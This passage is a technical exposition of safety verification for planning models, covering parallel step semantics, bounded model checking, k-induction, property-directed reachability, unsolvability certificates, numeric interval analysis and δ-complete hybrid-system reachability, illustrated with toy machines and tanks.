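Most efficient encodings let several actions share a step, since fewer steps make a smaller formula. Rintanen distinguishes two kinds of plan that allow this. In a ∀-step plan, the actions in a step must be executable in every order, with the same result. For plain STRIPS actions, this is Graphplan's rule against interference. In an ∃-step plan, only one order has to work. His example is a row of four Russian dolls, each fitting inside the next. Nesting them takes three ∀-steps, because the smallest doll must go in first, but only one ∃-step.

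Checking whether a set of actions meets the general ∃-step definition is intractable in the worst case, so Rintanen also gives a narrower version. It requires every precondition to be true at the start of the step and forbids any action from disabling a later one or changing its effects. *Planning as Satisfiability*, his undated online overview, describes two ∃-step encodings as the fastest in existence.

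For a verifier, the definition of a step changes the meaning of the horizon. The faulty machine has the same shortest violation under every definition, but the number of steps varies:

| What a step may contain | Grouping of the violation | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| a single action | arm; beam-start; open-door | 3 |
| actions that work in every order | arm; beam-start; open-door | 3 |
| actions with all preconditions true at the start, in one workable order | arm; beam-start and open-door | 2 |
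| any actions with one workable order | all three together | 1 |

Beam-start and open-door both need a shut door. If the beam starts first, the door is still shut and can then open, so both actions can occur in the same ∃-step. The faulty machine is therefore "safe for two steps" under the first two definitions but not under the others. Whether a mutex from a planning graph is valid also depends on the definition of a step. *Open* and *on* are mutex at layer 2, but adding that temporary mutex to an ∃-step formula would hide a real violation at step 2. Permanent mutexes are safe to add under any definition.

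A shared step can also pass through a forbidden state. Suppose the room behind the door needs ventilation, so a second rule forbids the door from being open while the fan is off. A new action, fan-start, turns on the fan. It doesn't interfere with open-door, so a plan may contain both in one step. The door is shut and the fan is off before the step, and the door is open and the fan is on afterwards, both of which are allowed. But if the door opens before the fan starts, the machine passes through the forbidden state where the door is open and the fan is off.

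A query over all trajectories finds that state, because the solver can choose a step that contains only open-door. As in the planning graph, the actions completed so far always form a smaller step, which the query covers at the same horizon. This also holds for ∃-steps, as long as the encoding never forces actions to occur together.

Checking a single parallel plan is different because the plan fixes both actions. A verifier that evaluates the rule only between steps will accept the door-and-fan plan. To catch the violation, it can fix the earlier steps and let the solver choose any subset of the actions in the step being checked.

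A query that also requires the plan to reach its goal, like the one in Shrinah and Eder's check, can miss the violation too. If the goal is to have the door open and the fan on, the shared step reaches it at *k* = 1, and the states before and after that step are both safe. Opening the door first takes two steps to reach the goal, so only a query at *k* = 2 finds the violation.

Mattmüller and Rintanen (2007), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals as Propositional Satisfiability*, addressed this problem for planners that have to obey rules about whole trajectories. Their encoding lets one action come before another in the same step only if the earlier action unconditionally makes every change the later one could make to facts in the rule. The first action in a step therefore makes all the changes that matter to the rule, and every intermediate state matches the final one on the facts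 in the rule. Open-door doesn't start the fan and fan-start doesn't open the door, so neither may come before the other and they can't share a step. Under the ventilation rule, a planner has to start the fan in one step and open the door in a later one.

Mattmüller and Rintanen guarantee that the constraints hold for at least one order of the actions in a shared step, but not for every order. Suppose the door must not open before the fan is on. An action "vent" opens the door and starts the fan at the same time, and an action "push" only opens the door and has no preconditions. The two may share a step because running vent first is safe. An executor that assumed any order was allowed could push the door open before the fan was on, so it needs the order as well as the plan. Mattmüller and Rintanen also exclude rules about "the next state", because splitting a shared step into single actions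 changes the number of states.

### How the work grows with the horizon

For a constraint on single states, the formula grows linearly with *k*. Encoding the radiation machine takes 10 variables and 35 clauses per step, plus 5 variables and 7 clauses for the two ends, so *k* = 20 gives 205 variables and 707 clauses. For general temporal rules, Biere and colleagues give a size quadratic in *k*.

The number of actions can be a bigger problem than the number of steps. An action that moves one of 10 objects between 20 locations has 4,000 versions, each with its own variable at every step. Splitting the action into separate choices of object, origin and destination reduces this to 50 variables per step. Rintanen notes that this split can prevent several actions from taking place in the same step, because each step then has only one choice of object.

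LiSAT, the system that Filipe and Behnke set out to improve in 2026, also avoids writing out the facts. It links each precondition to an earlier action that achieves it, rather than tracking the state. Since that action could be at any earlier step, the formula grows quadratically with the length of the plan. Filipe and Behnke restored an explicit state, which made the growth linear, but LiSAT still performed better in some domains.

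Linear growth in size does not mean linear growth in solving time. Biere and colleagues tested a circuit that gives several users exclusive access to a shared resource, with one cell per user. They checked whether every request is eventually granted, using the solvers SATO and PROVE, and found no counterexample at either horizon. The times are in seconds:

| Cells | SATO, *k* = 5 | SATO, *k* = 10 | PROVE, *k* = 5 | PROVE, *k* = 10 |
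|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 54 |
| 10 | 1 | 36 | 10 | 614 |
| 15 | 1 | 168 | 27 | 1,992 |

With 15 cells, doubling the horizon doubled SATO's memory use from 11 to 22 megabytes but increased its running time from about one second to nearly three minutes. When Biere and colleagues deliberately broke the circuit, both solvers found a counterexample in about a second or less at every size. These times are a poor guide to the speed of modern solvers and computers, but they show that ruling out a violation can take much longer than finding a short one.

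Mattmüller and Rintanen's measurements show how much sharing steps can help. They compared their encoding with one that allows a single action per step, on a transport task and on planetary rover tasks adapted from the 2006 planning competition. On the largest rover task, with 3,976 actions, the solver took 2.5 seconds with shared steps and found a plan of 8 steps. With single actions it needed more than an hour. (Building the formulas took far longer than solving them, and the whole run with shared steps lasted 573 seconds.)

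On that largest task, the solver showed that no plan has 13 actions or fewer, and it found one with 130. With only one action per step, it could not determine the shortest plan length within ten minutes per formula. If the goal had been an unsafe condition, a verifier might have been unable to tell whether it could be reached within 50 actions. Allowing actions to share a step makes it feasible to check longer sequences.

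The choice of solver also depends on whether the goal is to find a violation or to prove that none exists within the horizon. Kautz and Selman used Walksat, which makes random local changes to an assignment until it satisfies the formula, and Tableau, which searches systematically. On one large blocks problem, Walksat found a plan in 22 seconds, while Graphplan took over seven hours. Tableau never found that plan, but it proved that no shorter one exists. Walksat can therefore find violations quickly, but proving that there are none requires a systematic solver, because a violation may exist even when Walksat fails to find one.

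A systematic solver may still run out of time. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to prepare program code for a bounded model checker and runs each query with its own bound and time limit. The system records each outcome as verified clean, counterexample or inconclusive. Timeouts and errors that persist after a retry count as inconclusive, as does a successful run in which the checker had no conditions to check.

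## Extending a bounded result to all plan lengths

A SAT solver can prove that no three actions lead the interlocked radiation machine into its forbidden state, but the proof does not cover a fourth action. A proof with a larger horizon still leaves longer plans unchecked. To cover plans of every length, a verifier needs an argument that more steps cannot produce anything new. A planning graph provides one when it levels off with the unsafe condition still excluded, as it does for the interlocked machine. For the ring of three blocks, the graph levels off without excluding the ring, so proving that the ring is impossible requires a further argument.

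### When the record of failures stops growing

As Graphplan searches the graph backwards, it records the sets of goals it fails to achieve at each layer. Blum and Furst built a full termination test on this record. Once the graph has levelled off at layer *n*, Graphplan counts the sets recorded at that layer after each failed search from a later layer. If the count is the same after the searches from layers *t* − 1 and *t*, no plan of any length exists.

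To see why, write *S*(*i*, *t*) for the sets recorded at layer *i* once the search from layer *t* has failed.

1. Graphplan rejected each set in *S*(*n* + 1, *t*) by tracing it back to sets at layer *n* and finding all of those unsolvable. Any actions that achieve a set in *S*(*n* + 1, *t*) must therefore achieve a set in *S*(*n*, *t*) one step earlier.
2. All layers from *n* onwards are identical, so the search from layer *t* treats layer *n* + 1 just as the previous search treated layer *n*. Hence *S*(*n* + 1, *t*) = *S*(*n*, *t* − 1).
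3. The record never loses a set, so equal counts mean equal collections, and *S*(*n*, *t* − 1) = *S*(*n*, *t*). Together with step 2, this gives *S*(*n* + 1, *t*) = *S*(*n*, *t*).
4. Achieving any set in this collection therefore requires having achieved a set from the same collection one step before, and so on back to the start. None of the sets is true in the initial state, so no sequence of actions can ever achieve the first one.

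The graph for the three blocks levels off at layer 2, where the record holds one set, the ring. The search from layer 3 adds nothing to the record, so the count stays at 1 and Graphplan stops. In effect, it has found that the blocks can form a ring only if they already formed one a step earlier.

The test eventually succeeds on every unsolvable problem, because the count never falls and has a maximum. But that maximum is exponential in the size of the layer, so the test may take a very long time to succeed.

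### How far is far enough

The distance of a state is the number of actions in the shortest sequence that leads to it from the start. A bounded check covers every reachable state if its horizon is at least the greatest distance of any reachable state. Such a horizon is called a completeness threshold, and one always exists. The smallest is 3 for the faulty machine and 2 for the interlocked one. The interlocked machine's clean result at *k* = 2 is therefore a proof for all plan lengths, but the faulty machine gives the same clean result at *k* = 2, and nothing in either check shows which result is a proof.

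Finding the greatest distance is the hard part. Listing all the reachable states would reveal it, but that list would also answer the safety question directly. A SAT solver cannot easily confirm a guess either. To confirm that 2 is enough, it would have to show that every state reachable in three actions is also reachable in fewer. This claim has the form "for every trajectory there is another one", whereas a SAT query only tests whether some assignment exists.

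An upper bound can be used instead, since a horizon that is too large wastes time but misses nothing. The crudest bound is the total number of states minus one, which is 31 for the radiation machine. Eriksson and Helmert (2020) say in *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability* that most SAT planners use either this bound or none. They add that a planner can reach this bound only on very simple tasks, where listing the states would be vastly more efficient.

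Biere and colleagues proposed a tighter bound, the recurrence diameter, which is the length of the longest trajectory that never visits a state twice. A SAT solver can test for such trajectories if the formula requires all states in the trajectory to differ. In the faulty machine, the sequence open-door, arm, shut-door, beam-start, open-door visits all six reachable states without a repeat, so the longest such trajectory from the start has 5 actions. In the interlocked machine, the longest has 4. Both bounds are slightly larger than needed.

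*Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) notes that the recurrence diameter can be exponentially larger than the diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two states. For example, 20 actions are enough to reach any setting of a panel of 20 independent switches, but a sequence of single flips can visit all 1,048,576 settings without repeating one. A verifier that relied on the recurrence diameter would have to check 1,048,575 steps instead of 20.

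*Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) reports that existing methods for computing the recurrence diameter take doubly exponential time in the worst case and are useful only on small abstractions, where the results help bound other quantities. No algorithm bounds the recurrence diameter of a whole system by combining bounds on its parts. The switches suggest why, since each one alone has a recurrence diameter of 1, and these add up to only 20, which is far too low for the whole panel.

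Eriksson and Helmert credit Abdulaziz, Gretton and Norrish (2017) with nontrivial bounds on plan length, and say that these have changed the situation "somewhat". They judged that, in 2020, a SAT planner using such bounds could still rarely compete with other ways of proving that no plan exists.

### Induction

Induction does not require a bound on how far reachable states are from the initial state. It requires an inductive invariant, a condition that is true in the initial state and preserved by every action. Algorithms for finding mutex groups search for this kind of condition.

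Not every action of the interlocked machine preserves the rule "never *open* and *on* together", although it looks like an obvious candidate. A state in which *shut*, *on* and *off* are all true satisfies the rule as long as *open* is false. Open-door needs *shut* and *off*, so it is applicable there, and it produces a state in which *open* and *on* are both true. The machine can never be in the first state, since its beam cannot be on and off at once, but the rule alone does not exclude that state. Beam-start can break the rule in the same way from a state in which *open*, *shut* and *armed* are true.

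We can fix this by proving a stronger claim, which adds the conditions that *open* and *shut* are never both true and that *on* and *off* are never both true. The initial state, where only *shut* and *off* are true, satisfies all three conditions. The table shows why each action preserves each condition.

| Action | Not both *open* and *on* | Not both *open* and *shut* | Not both *on* and *off* |
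|---|---|---|---|
| open-door | *off* was true, so *on* was false | deletes *shut* | changes neither |
| shut-door | deletes *open* | deletes *open* | changes neither |
| arm | changes neither | changes neither | changes neither |
| beam-start | *shut* was true, so *open* was false | changes neither | deletes *off* |
| beam-stop | deletes *on* | changes neither | deletes *on* |

The interlocked machine is therefore safe at every horizon. Sixteen of the 32 possible assignments satisfy the three conditions, and the machine can reach only five of those, so the proof did not require computing the exact reachable set. In the faulty machine, open-door no longer requires *off*, so the first entry in the table fails. Applying open-door in the state {*shut*, *on*, *armed*}, which satisfies all three conditions, leads directly to the violation.

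These three conditions are also the mutexes that remain when the interlocked machine's planning graph levels off. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, point out that no action can ever leave the set of states containing none of the pairs excluded by *h*². The mutexes in a levelled-off graph therefore form an inductive invariant, which can be found by building the graph instead of guessing.

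A verifier that doesn't know the extra conditions can try *k*-induction, which asks for less. Ordinary induction requires that no safe state can lead to an unsafe one. With *k*-induction, this only has to hold after *k* safe states in a row:

- **Base case:** no trajectory from the initial state is unsafe at steps 0 to *k* − 1. This is an ordinary bounded check.
- **Induction step:** no run of *k* consecutive safe states, starting anywhere, can continue with an action that leads to an unsafe state.

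If the base case and the induction step both hold, no violation exists at any plan length. By the base case, a first violation could occur only at step *k* or later. The *k* states before it would all be safe, and the induction step rules out a violation immediately after *k* consecutive safe states.

A longer run helps because there are often few states that could lead to an impossible state. In the interlocked machine, however, the action *arm* can be applied repeatedly in the state {*shut*, *on*, *off*}, and after the first time it changes nothing. A run of safe states before the violation can therefore be arbitrarily long, and the induction step fails for every *k*. Requiring all the states in the run to differ fixes this, and the proof remains sound because a shortest violation never visits the same state twice.

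With this requirement, *k* = 3 is enough. If *on* and *off* are both true in the last safe state, they were both true throughout the run, because no action can create that combination. The only action that keeps both true and leads from one safe state to a different one is arm, and it can do so only once. So at most two different safe states can come before the violation. The same is true if *open* and *shut* are both true. This proves the rule about the door and the beam for all plan lengths without adding mutexes. For the faulty machine, the base case also passes at *k* = 3, but the induction step fails on a run the machine can actually perform (arm, beam-start, open-door). At *k* = 4, the violation appears in the base case.

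In a finite model, *k*-induction with distinct states always gives an answer eventually. But *k* may have to grow until it exceeds the length of the longest run of distinct safe states, which in models like the panel of switches can be exponential, as the recurrence diameter is. The usual way to keep *k* small is to add invariants. For example, *k* = 1 suffices for the interlocked machine when the two mutexes are added.

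### Property-directed reachability

The conditions that made the induction work came from an analyst or from a planning graph, which computes every mutex, including those the proof doesn't need. Property-directed reachability (PDR, also known as IC3) finds the conditions that a particular proof needs. Aaron Bradley published it in 2010 as a method for checking hardware. *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability* (Een, Mishchenko and Brayton) describes it as the first truly new algorithm of its kind since 2003.

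In its original form, PDR keeps a series of layers. Layer 0 is the initial state, and layer *i* is a list of conditions that every state within *i* steps of the start satisfies. Each layer is thus an over-approximation, and at first all of them except layer 0 are empty lists that allow everything. PDR then works through the horizons one by one, tightening the layers as it goes:

1. Ask whether a state allowed by layer *k* − 1 could lead to an unsafe state in one action.
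2. If so, take the facts that the earlier state needs as a new target, and ask the same question about it one layer down. A chain that gets back to the initial state is a counterexample.
3. If nothing in the layer below leads to a target, block it. Drop as many of its facts as possible while it stays unreachable from that layer, and add the condition that the remaining facts are never all true together.
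4. Once the horizon is clear, copy each condition forward to the next layer if one action from the current layer cannot break it.
5. Stop if two neighbouring layers are equal.

Each query concerns a single action, so the formulas don't grow with the horizon as they do in bounded model checking.

For the interlocked machine, the first target is the unsafe condition *open* and *on*. At horizon 1, no action from the initial state makes *on* true, so the target is unreachable and layer 1 gets the condition "not *on*".

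At horizon 2, beam-start could complete the violation from a state with *shut*, *open* and *armed*. Layer 1 still allows that combination, so PDR targets it next. No single action from the start produces a state with both *shut* and *open*, so PDR adds "not both *shut* and *open*" to layer 1. No state in that layer can then reach the violation in one action, so PDR adds "not both *open* and *on*" to layer 2. No action can break the condition on the door, so PDR copies it forward.

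At horizon 3, open-door could complete the violation from a state with *shut*, *off* and *on*, the impossible combination that made the first attempt at induction fail. No state in layer 1 leads to this one. PDR finds that *shut* is irrelevant and adds "not both *on* and *off*" to layer 2. This rules out a violation at horizon 3, and after PDR copies conditions forward, layers 2 and 3 contain the same three conditions.

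Every action from a state in layer 2 leads to a state in layer 3. Since the two layers are equal, no action leads out of them, and PDR has found the inductive invariant in the previous table without any hint. On the faulty machine, the target at horizon 3 is just *shut* and *on*. PDR traces it back through beam-start and arm to the initial state, which gives the same counterexample as before.

The more facts PDR can drop from a blocked target, the more assignments it rules out at once. The combination *shut*, *off* and *on* covers 4 of the 32 assignments, and dropping *shut* doubles that to 8. In a large model, dropping twenty facts rules out about a million times as many assignments. *Property Directed Reachability for Automated Planning* (Suda, 2014) describes the simplest way of doing this, which is to remove the facts one at a time and put a fact back if the target becomes reachable without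 it. This takes an extra query for each fact, but Suda's experiments show that it matters on hard problems.

Sometimes PDR has nothing to drop. Suda ran his planner on an unsolvable sliding puzzle with 8 tiles in a 3 × 3 grid. The run took about a day and ended with 181,440 conditions, exactly half the number of states in the puzzle. The initial state and the goal lie in different halves of the state space. PDR needed as many conditions to describe the goal's half as there are states in it, so listing those states would have been no worse.

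Suda adapted the method to planning and reversed its direction, so the search runs forwards from the initial state and layer *i* over-approximates the states from which the goal is at most *i* steps away. He also replaced the SAT solver with a procedure that tries every action in the current state. If no action leads into the next layer, the procedure collects a reason why each one fails, such as a missing precondition, and combines the reasons into a small set of facts to block. Each query takes polynomial time.

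His planner, PDRplan, solved 1,333 of 1,561 competition problems within half an hour each, slightly more than a leading SAT planner (1,310) but fewer than the heuristic planner LAMA-2011 (1,437). Most of these problems have solutions. For a verifier, the more relevant test is his smaller one on 183 problems with none:

| Method | Problems proved unsolvable |
|---|---|
| PDRplan, searching forwards | 75 |
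| PDRplan, searching backwards | 79 |
| PDR with a SAT solver, forwards | 66 |
| PDR with a SAT solver, backwards | 94 |
| The same, without copying conditions forward | 61 |
| Listing all reachable states | 66 |
| Merge-and-shrink, the better of two versions in each domain | 10 to 25 per domain where it led |

| Merge-and-shrink, all domains together (the same total for both versions) | 119 |

Merge-and-shrink groups states into a small abstract model and looks for a path there. It did best overall, though the figures for it and for listing states come from an earlier experiment on different machines. The per-domain range in the table leaves out one domain, where merge-and-shrink led with only 9 problems. PDR solved the most problems in four of the eight domains, so neither method replaces the other. Copying conditions forward made little difference on problems that have solutions, but without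 it the best version of PDR found a third fewer proofs.

Suda also argues that Graphplan is essentially a version of PDR. A mutex is a condition on two facts, and a recorded set of unsolvable goals is a condition on several, so PDR could store both directly in its layers. Blum and Furst's termination test then looks much like PDR's check for two equal layers. The algorithms differ in that Graphplan computes all the mutexes of a layer before it searches, while PDR adds a condition only when a search fails. The original Graphplan also records each unsolvable set whole, without looking for a smaller unsolvable subset.

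### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to trust because anyone can replay it. To accept a verdict that plans of every length are safe, people used to have to trust the program that produced it, and such programs have bugs. The organisers of a 2016 competition for proving planning tasks unsolvable could only discourage guessing, by disqualifying a planner from any domain in which it wrongly declared a task unsolvable.

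Eriksson, Röger and Helmert proposed that the planner should output a certificate, which is a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. Such a set exists exactly when the task has no solution. If the goal is the unsafe condition, the set is an inductive invariant that proves safety. For the interlocked machine, the three mutexes are enough to define such a set. A checker tests the initial state, the unsafe condition and each of the five actions, regardless of how the mutexes were found.

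A certificate is useful only if it can be checked quickly, which depends on how the planner represents the set. Eriksson and colleagues prove that checking takes polynomial time for three common representations: binary decision diagrams, formulas whose clauses have at most two literals, and Horn formulas, whose clauses have at most one unnegated literal. Mutexes can be written in either of the last two forms. The same framework covers searches that list states, symbolic searches and several heuristics.

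In their first experiment, on 702 unsolvable tasks, producing and checking certificates took a lot of computation. The planner had 30 minutes for each task and the checker four hours. A search with the heuristic *h*max, which ignores deletes, proved 212 tasks unsolvable and wrote certificates for 136 of them within the limits. The checker confirmed 123 of these. With merge-and-shrink, the planner proved 223 tasks unsolvable and wrote 191 certificates, of which the checker confirmed 155.

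PDR suits certificates much better because its final layer is already the proof. Eriksson and Helmert added certificates to Suda's planner and ran it on a nearly identical collection of 704 tasks. It solved 388 without certificates and 384 with them, and the checker confirmed 382. The certificates averaged less than half a mebibyte. Those from the two heuristic searches were up to five orders of magnitude larger, because a heuristic search has to account for the states it visited one by one.

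When PDR relies on a SAT solver, the checker would have to trust the solver as well. To avoid this, Eriksson and Helmert include the solver's proofs in the certificate, since almost all SAT solvers can write them. In a bounded check, another program can likewise use the solver's proof to confirm that the formula for *k* steps is unsatisfiable.

More recent work certifies the cost of plans. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) expresses the central argument for a plan's optimality as a proof that existing checkers such as VeriPB can verify. Such certificates can also establish bounded safety. If every action costs 1 and the goal is the unsafe condition, a certificate that the cheapest plan costs 12 proves that no plan reaches the unsafe condition within 11 steps. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses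 planning problems in which actions have durations.

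## Numeric quantities and uncertain outcomes

True-or-false facts poorly describe quantities such as the level in a tank or the dose a patient has received. The models so far also give every action exactly one result, but a real valve sometimes sticks. Bounded checks can handle both numbers and uncertainty, but numbers make the over-approximations looser, and with uncertainty, "safe for *k* steps" can have more than one meaning.

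### Layers of ranges

Suppose two tanks, A and B, start with 5 units of water each. At each step, an operator moves one unit from A to B or from B to A, if the source tank has at least one unit. The safety rule requires the total to stay below 13. Every move leaves the total at 10, so the system is safe.

In a planning graph for numbers, each layer stores the lowest and highest possible value of every variable. *COLIN* (2014), a paper on planning with continuous change, describes the usual rules, which come from the planner Metric-FF:

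- An increase raises the upper bound and leaves the lower bound alone.
- A decrease lowers the lower bound and leaves the upper bound alone.
- An assignment moves a bound only if the new value lies outside the current range.
- A condition passes if the most favourable values in the ranges satisfy it.

| Layer | Range of A | Range of B | Highest A + B in the ranges | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
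| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 14 | 10 |

The check therefore certifies the first step but raises a false alarm at the second. Either tank can hold 7 units after two steps, but the ranges don't show that one tank gains only what the other loses. *COLIN* gives a similar example, in which an action needs *a* + *b* ≥ 3 and both variables have an upper bound of 2. The action passes the test even if the timings that make *a* high conflict with those that make *b* high. The planner uses the test only as a filter, then solves a linear program to check whether the action can take place.

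Both bounds are necessary. A planner that drops deletes cannot also drop decreases, because a condition can require a low value. If the rule were that tank A must never fall below 4, an analysis without decreases would certify the rule at every horizon, even though two transfers break it.

The ranges also depend on whether a step can contain more than one action. If tank A had two inlet valves that each add 2 units, opening one valve could raise its upper bound by 2, but opening both in the same step would raise it by 4. A verifier that allows several actions in one step has to add up their increases, or it could miss a violation.

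Unlike layers of facts, layers of ranges may never stop changing. The upper bounds of the two tanks rise by 1 at every step, even past the 10 units that exist, because each tank's range always includes enough water for another transfer. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) notes that repeated increases can produce exponentially many layers. For example, a limit of a million takes only seven digits to write, but a tank that gains one unit per step needs a million layers to reach it. Treating a variable as unbounded once some action can keep increasing it avoids this problem. This is still sound, but it discards the number of steps, so a verifier can no longer certify a limit that holds only up to some horizon.

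*Interval-Based Relaxation for General Numeric Planning*, by Scala, Haslum and colleagues, extends the same approach to non-linear conditions and effects. Its estimates are "pruning-safe", meaning they rule out a state only if the goal is unreachable from it. *Lifted Successor Generation in Numeric Planning* (2025) uses intervals to discard actions before writing out every combination of objects. Its test never rejects a condition that can be satisfied, though it may fail to detect an impossible one.

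### Richer shapes

On a graph of A against B, the two ranges form a rectangle, but the tanks' reachable states lie on a diagonal line across it. Adding a range for A + B removes the false alarm. Transfers don't change the sum, so its range is 10 to 10 in every layer, and the rule holds for any number of steps.

An analysis can track a range for the sum and difference of every pair of variables, as well as for each variable. The resulting shapes are called octagons. For *n* variables, an octagon has 2*n*² bounds, while a rectangle, which limits only the individual variables, has 2*n*. With 100 variables, that is 20,000 bounds instead of 200.

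Octagons have the same kind of weakness as pairs of facts. Suppose three tanks hold 5 units each. After two transfers, each tank holds between 3 and 7 units, and each pair holds between 8 and 12. Six units in every tank would satisfy all these bounds, but the total would be 18 instead of 15. Checking the limit "total below 17" would therefore raise a false alarm.

Template polyhedra are more general. The analyst chooses a list of combinations of quantities in advance, such as the total of all three tanks, and the analysis keeps the tightest bounds it can find for each. This removes the false alarm if the list contains the right combination. But updating a bound requires solving an optimisation problem over the whole shape, whereas updating a simple range takes only an addition or subtraction.

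Another method is to count actions. If there are *x* transfers from A to B and *y* from B to A, A holds 5 − *x* + *y* and B holds 5 + *x* − *y*. The sum is always 10, so a linear program immediately finds that 13 is impossible. *COLIN* describes a planner, LPRPG, that uses linear programs to capture interactions between actions. LPRPG's estimates are more accurate than those from ranges, but it accepts only linear effects. Scala, Haslum and Thiébaux, in *Heuristics for Numeric Planning via Subgoaling*, improve on ranges by accounting for some of the harmful interactions between effects.

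### Continuous change and the tolerance δ

A radiation dose rises continuously while the beam is on, so a list of separate steps can't describe it exactly. A hybrid system combines continuous change with sudden jumps. It has modes, such as beam on and beam off, and each mode has equations for how quantities change over time. An action such as beam-stop makes the system jump to another mode.

The horizon has two parts, a maximum number of jumps *k* and a maximum time *M* between jumps. A run with three jumps has four continuous stretches. The last stretch can end at any moment up to *M*, so testing the state at its end covers every moment in that stretch.

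Even with both limits, no algorithm can decide the question for every hybrid system, or even for every system in some quite simple classes. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) gets around this by weakening every formula in the model by a small error δ, so that *t* ≥ 0 becomes *t* ≥ −δ and an equation only has to hold to within δ. In the paper's model of a bouncing ball, for example, the ball bounces when its height is exactly 0, but after the weakening it may bounce at any height between −δ and δ.

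Every run of the exact model is also a run of the weakened one, which makes the weakened model an over-approximation. The solver gives one of two answers:

- **Unsatisfiable:** the exact model cannot reach an unsafe state within the bounds. This is a proof, and the tolerance does not weaken it.
- **δ-satisfiable:** the weakened model can reach the weakened unsafe region. The exact model may or may not be able to.

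Sometimes the exact model is safe and the weakened one is not. Both answers are then correct, and the solver may return either.

In the two-tank example, let δ be 0.01. In the weakened model, each tank can then start with up to 5.01 units, and each transfer can leave each tank with 0.01 units more than it should have. The total can therefore be as high as 10.02 + 0.02*k* after *k* transfers. The weakened unsafe condition is a total of at least 12.99. With up to 148 transfers, the total can't reach 12.99, so the solver must return "unsatisfiable". From 149 transfers on, the solver may return either answer, although the real total is still 10.

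A smaller δ postpones this but doesn't always help. If the rule were that the total must never exceed 10, the weakened unsafe condition would be a total above 10 − δ. The starting total of 10 meets that condition for every positive δ, so the solver could always return "δ-satisfiable" even though the exact model is safe.

Gao and colleagues argue that a system in this position should count as unsafe for any reasonable δ, since real machines are always subject to small disturbances. *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014) similarly describes such formulas as fragile. Gao and colleagues' argument is good if δ matches the disturbances that will affect the machine. But δ applies to the formulas rather than to physical quantities, so its meaning depends on the model's units. A tolerance of 0.01 on a height is a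 centimetre if the model uses metres and a hundredth of a millimetre if it uses millimetres.

With the tolerance, the bounded question becomes decidable for a very wide class of systems. For many systems with differential equations it is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. Gao and colleagues built a tool for this question, dReach, which uses an SMT solver, a program that combines SAT solving with reasoning about numbers. For a bouncing ball with air drag, dReach took 8 seconds with 10 jumps and 39 seconds with 20. On a quadcopter model with four modes, it took 2.8 seconds to show that one set of target states could not be reached within three jumps. It could not handle a simpler system of three equations, which another tool handled efficiently. *SMT-Based Nonlinear PDDL+ Planning* (Bryce, Gao and colleagues, 2015) also encodes planning problems as hybrid systems for an SMT solver, but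 uses the solver to find plans.

### Proving that a car has no plan

When a planner for hybrid systems returns nothing, its user can't tell whether no plan exists or the planner failed to find one. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, used dReach to settle such cases. In one example, a car starts at rest and must travel at least 30 units and come to rest again within 50 units of time. The accelerate and decelerate actions change its acceleration by 1, within limits of −1 and 1, and the stop action ends the trip. The planner SMTPlan+ found a plan with four actions: accelerate, decelerate, decelerate, stop.

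It found no plan for three stricter versions of the problem, so Sarwar checked those with dReach, with δ set to 0.01:

| Version of the problem | Depth *k* | Time in seconds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decelerate action | 10 | 0.3 | unsatisfiable |
| No decelerate action | 20 | 1.3 | unsatisfiable |
| Fewer than two decelerate actions | 10 | 541 | unsatisfiable |
| Fewer than two decelerate actions | 13 | 4,011 | unsatisfiable |
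| Fewer than four actions in total | 10 | 1.9 | unsatisfiable |
| Fewer than four actions in total | 20 | 8.2 | unsatisfiable |

For the version with fewer than two decelerate actions, adding three steps made the run take more than seven times as long. At depths beyond 13, dReach had not finished after 48 hours.

These results cover plans only up to the depth in the table. That is enough for the last version, because a plan with fewer than four actions always fits within ten steps. The other two versions need a separate argument for longer plans. A short one covers every length, including those the solver took days to check. Without decelerate, the car's acceleration never falls, so the car can't slow down once it has started moving. A single decelerate can cancel an earlier accelerate, but then the car keeps rolling. If the car decelerates first, it goes backwards and is still behind its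 starting point when it next comes to rest.

If the answer is "δ-satisfiable", Sarwar divides δ by ten and tries again. If δ reaches 10⁻⁶, it stops and the result is inconclusive. This procedure may never give a proof for a rule with no margin, such as "the total must never exceed 10".

### Outcomes the controller does not choose

If an action has several possible outcomes, a verifier can check whether some outcome leads to a violation, or whether the controller can avoid a violation whatever the outcome. In a third case, the controller cannot observe the outcome, for example when it must keep a tank's level between 4 and 6 without a gauge.

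Suppose the level starts at 5. At each step, the controller adds one unit, removes one or does nothing, and then an uncontrolled flow raises or lowers the level by one. The check applies to the level after both changes.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can some choice and some outcome break the rule? | Yes, in one step |
| Can a controller with a gauge always keep to the rule? | Yes, for ever |
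| Can a controller without a gauge always keep to it? | For one step only |
| Can a controller with a gauge but no working drain always keep to it? | For one step only |

To answer the first question, the verifier replaces each action with one ordinary action for each possible outcome, then searches as before. If it finds no violation, the system is safe under every controller. If it finds one, a careful controller may still be able to prevent it, because the search also picks the outcomes, which a controller can't do.

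For a controller with a gauge, the calculation runs backwards. Let *K*₀ be the set of allowed states. Then

*K*ₜ₊₁ = all states in *K*₀ where some action has all its outcomes in *K*ₜ

and *K*ₖ contains exactly the states from which the controller can guarantee safety for *k* steps. At level 4 the controller can add a unit, at 5 it can do nothing, and at 6 it can remove a unit. Each time, the next level is 4 or 6. *K*₁ is therefore the same as *K*₀, and so is every later set, which proves that the controller can keep the level safe for ever.

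If the drain is broken, the controller can no longer remove water. At level 6, the flow might then raise the level to 7, so *K*₁ contains only 4 and 5. From either level, every choice could lead outside *K*₁, so *K*₂ is empty. Level 5 therefore passes a one-step check even though no controller can guarantee safety for two steps.

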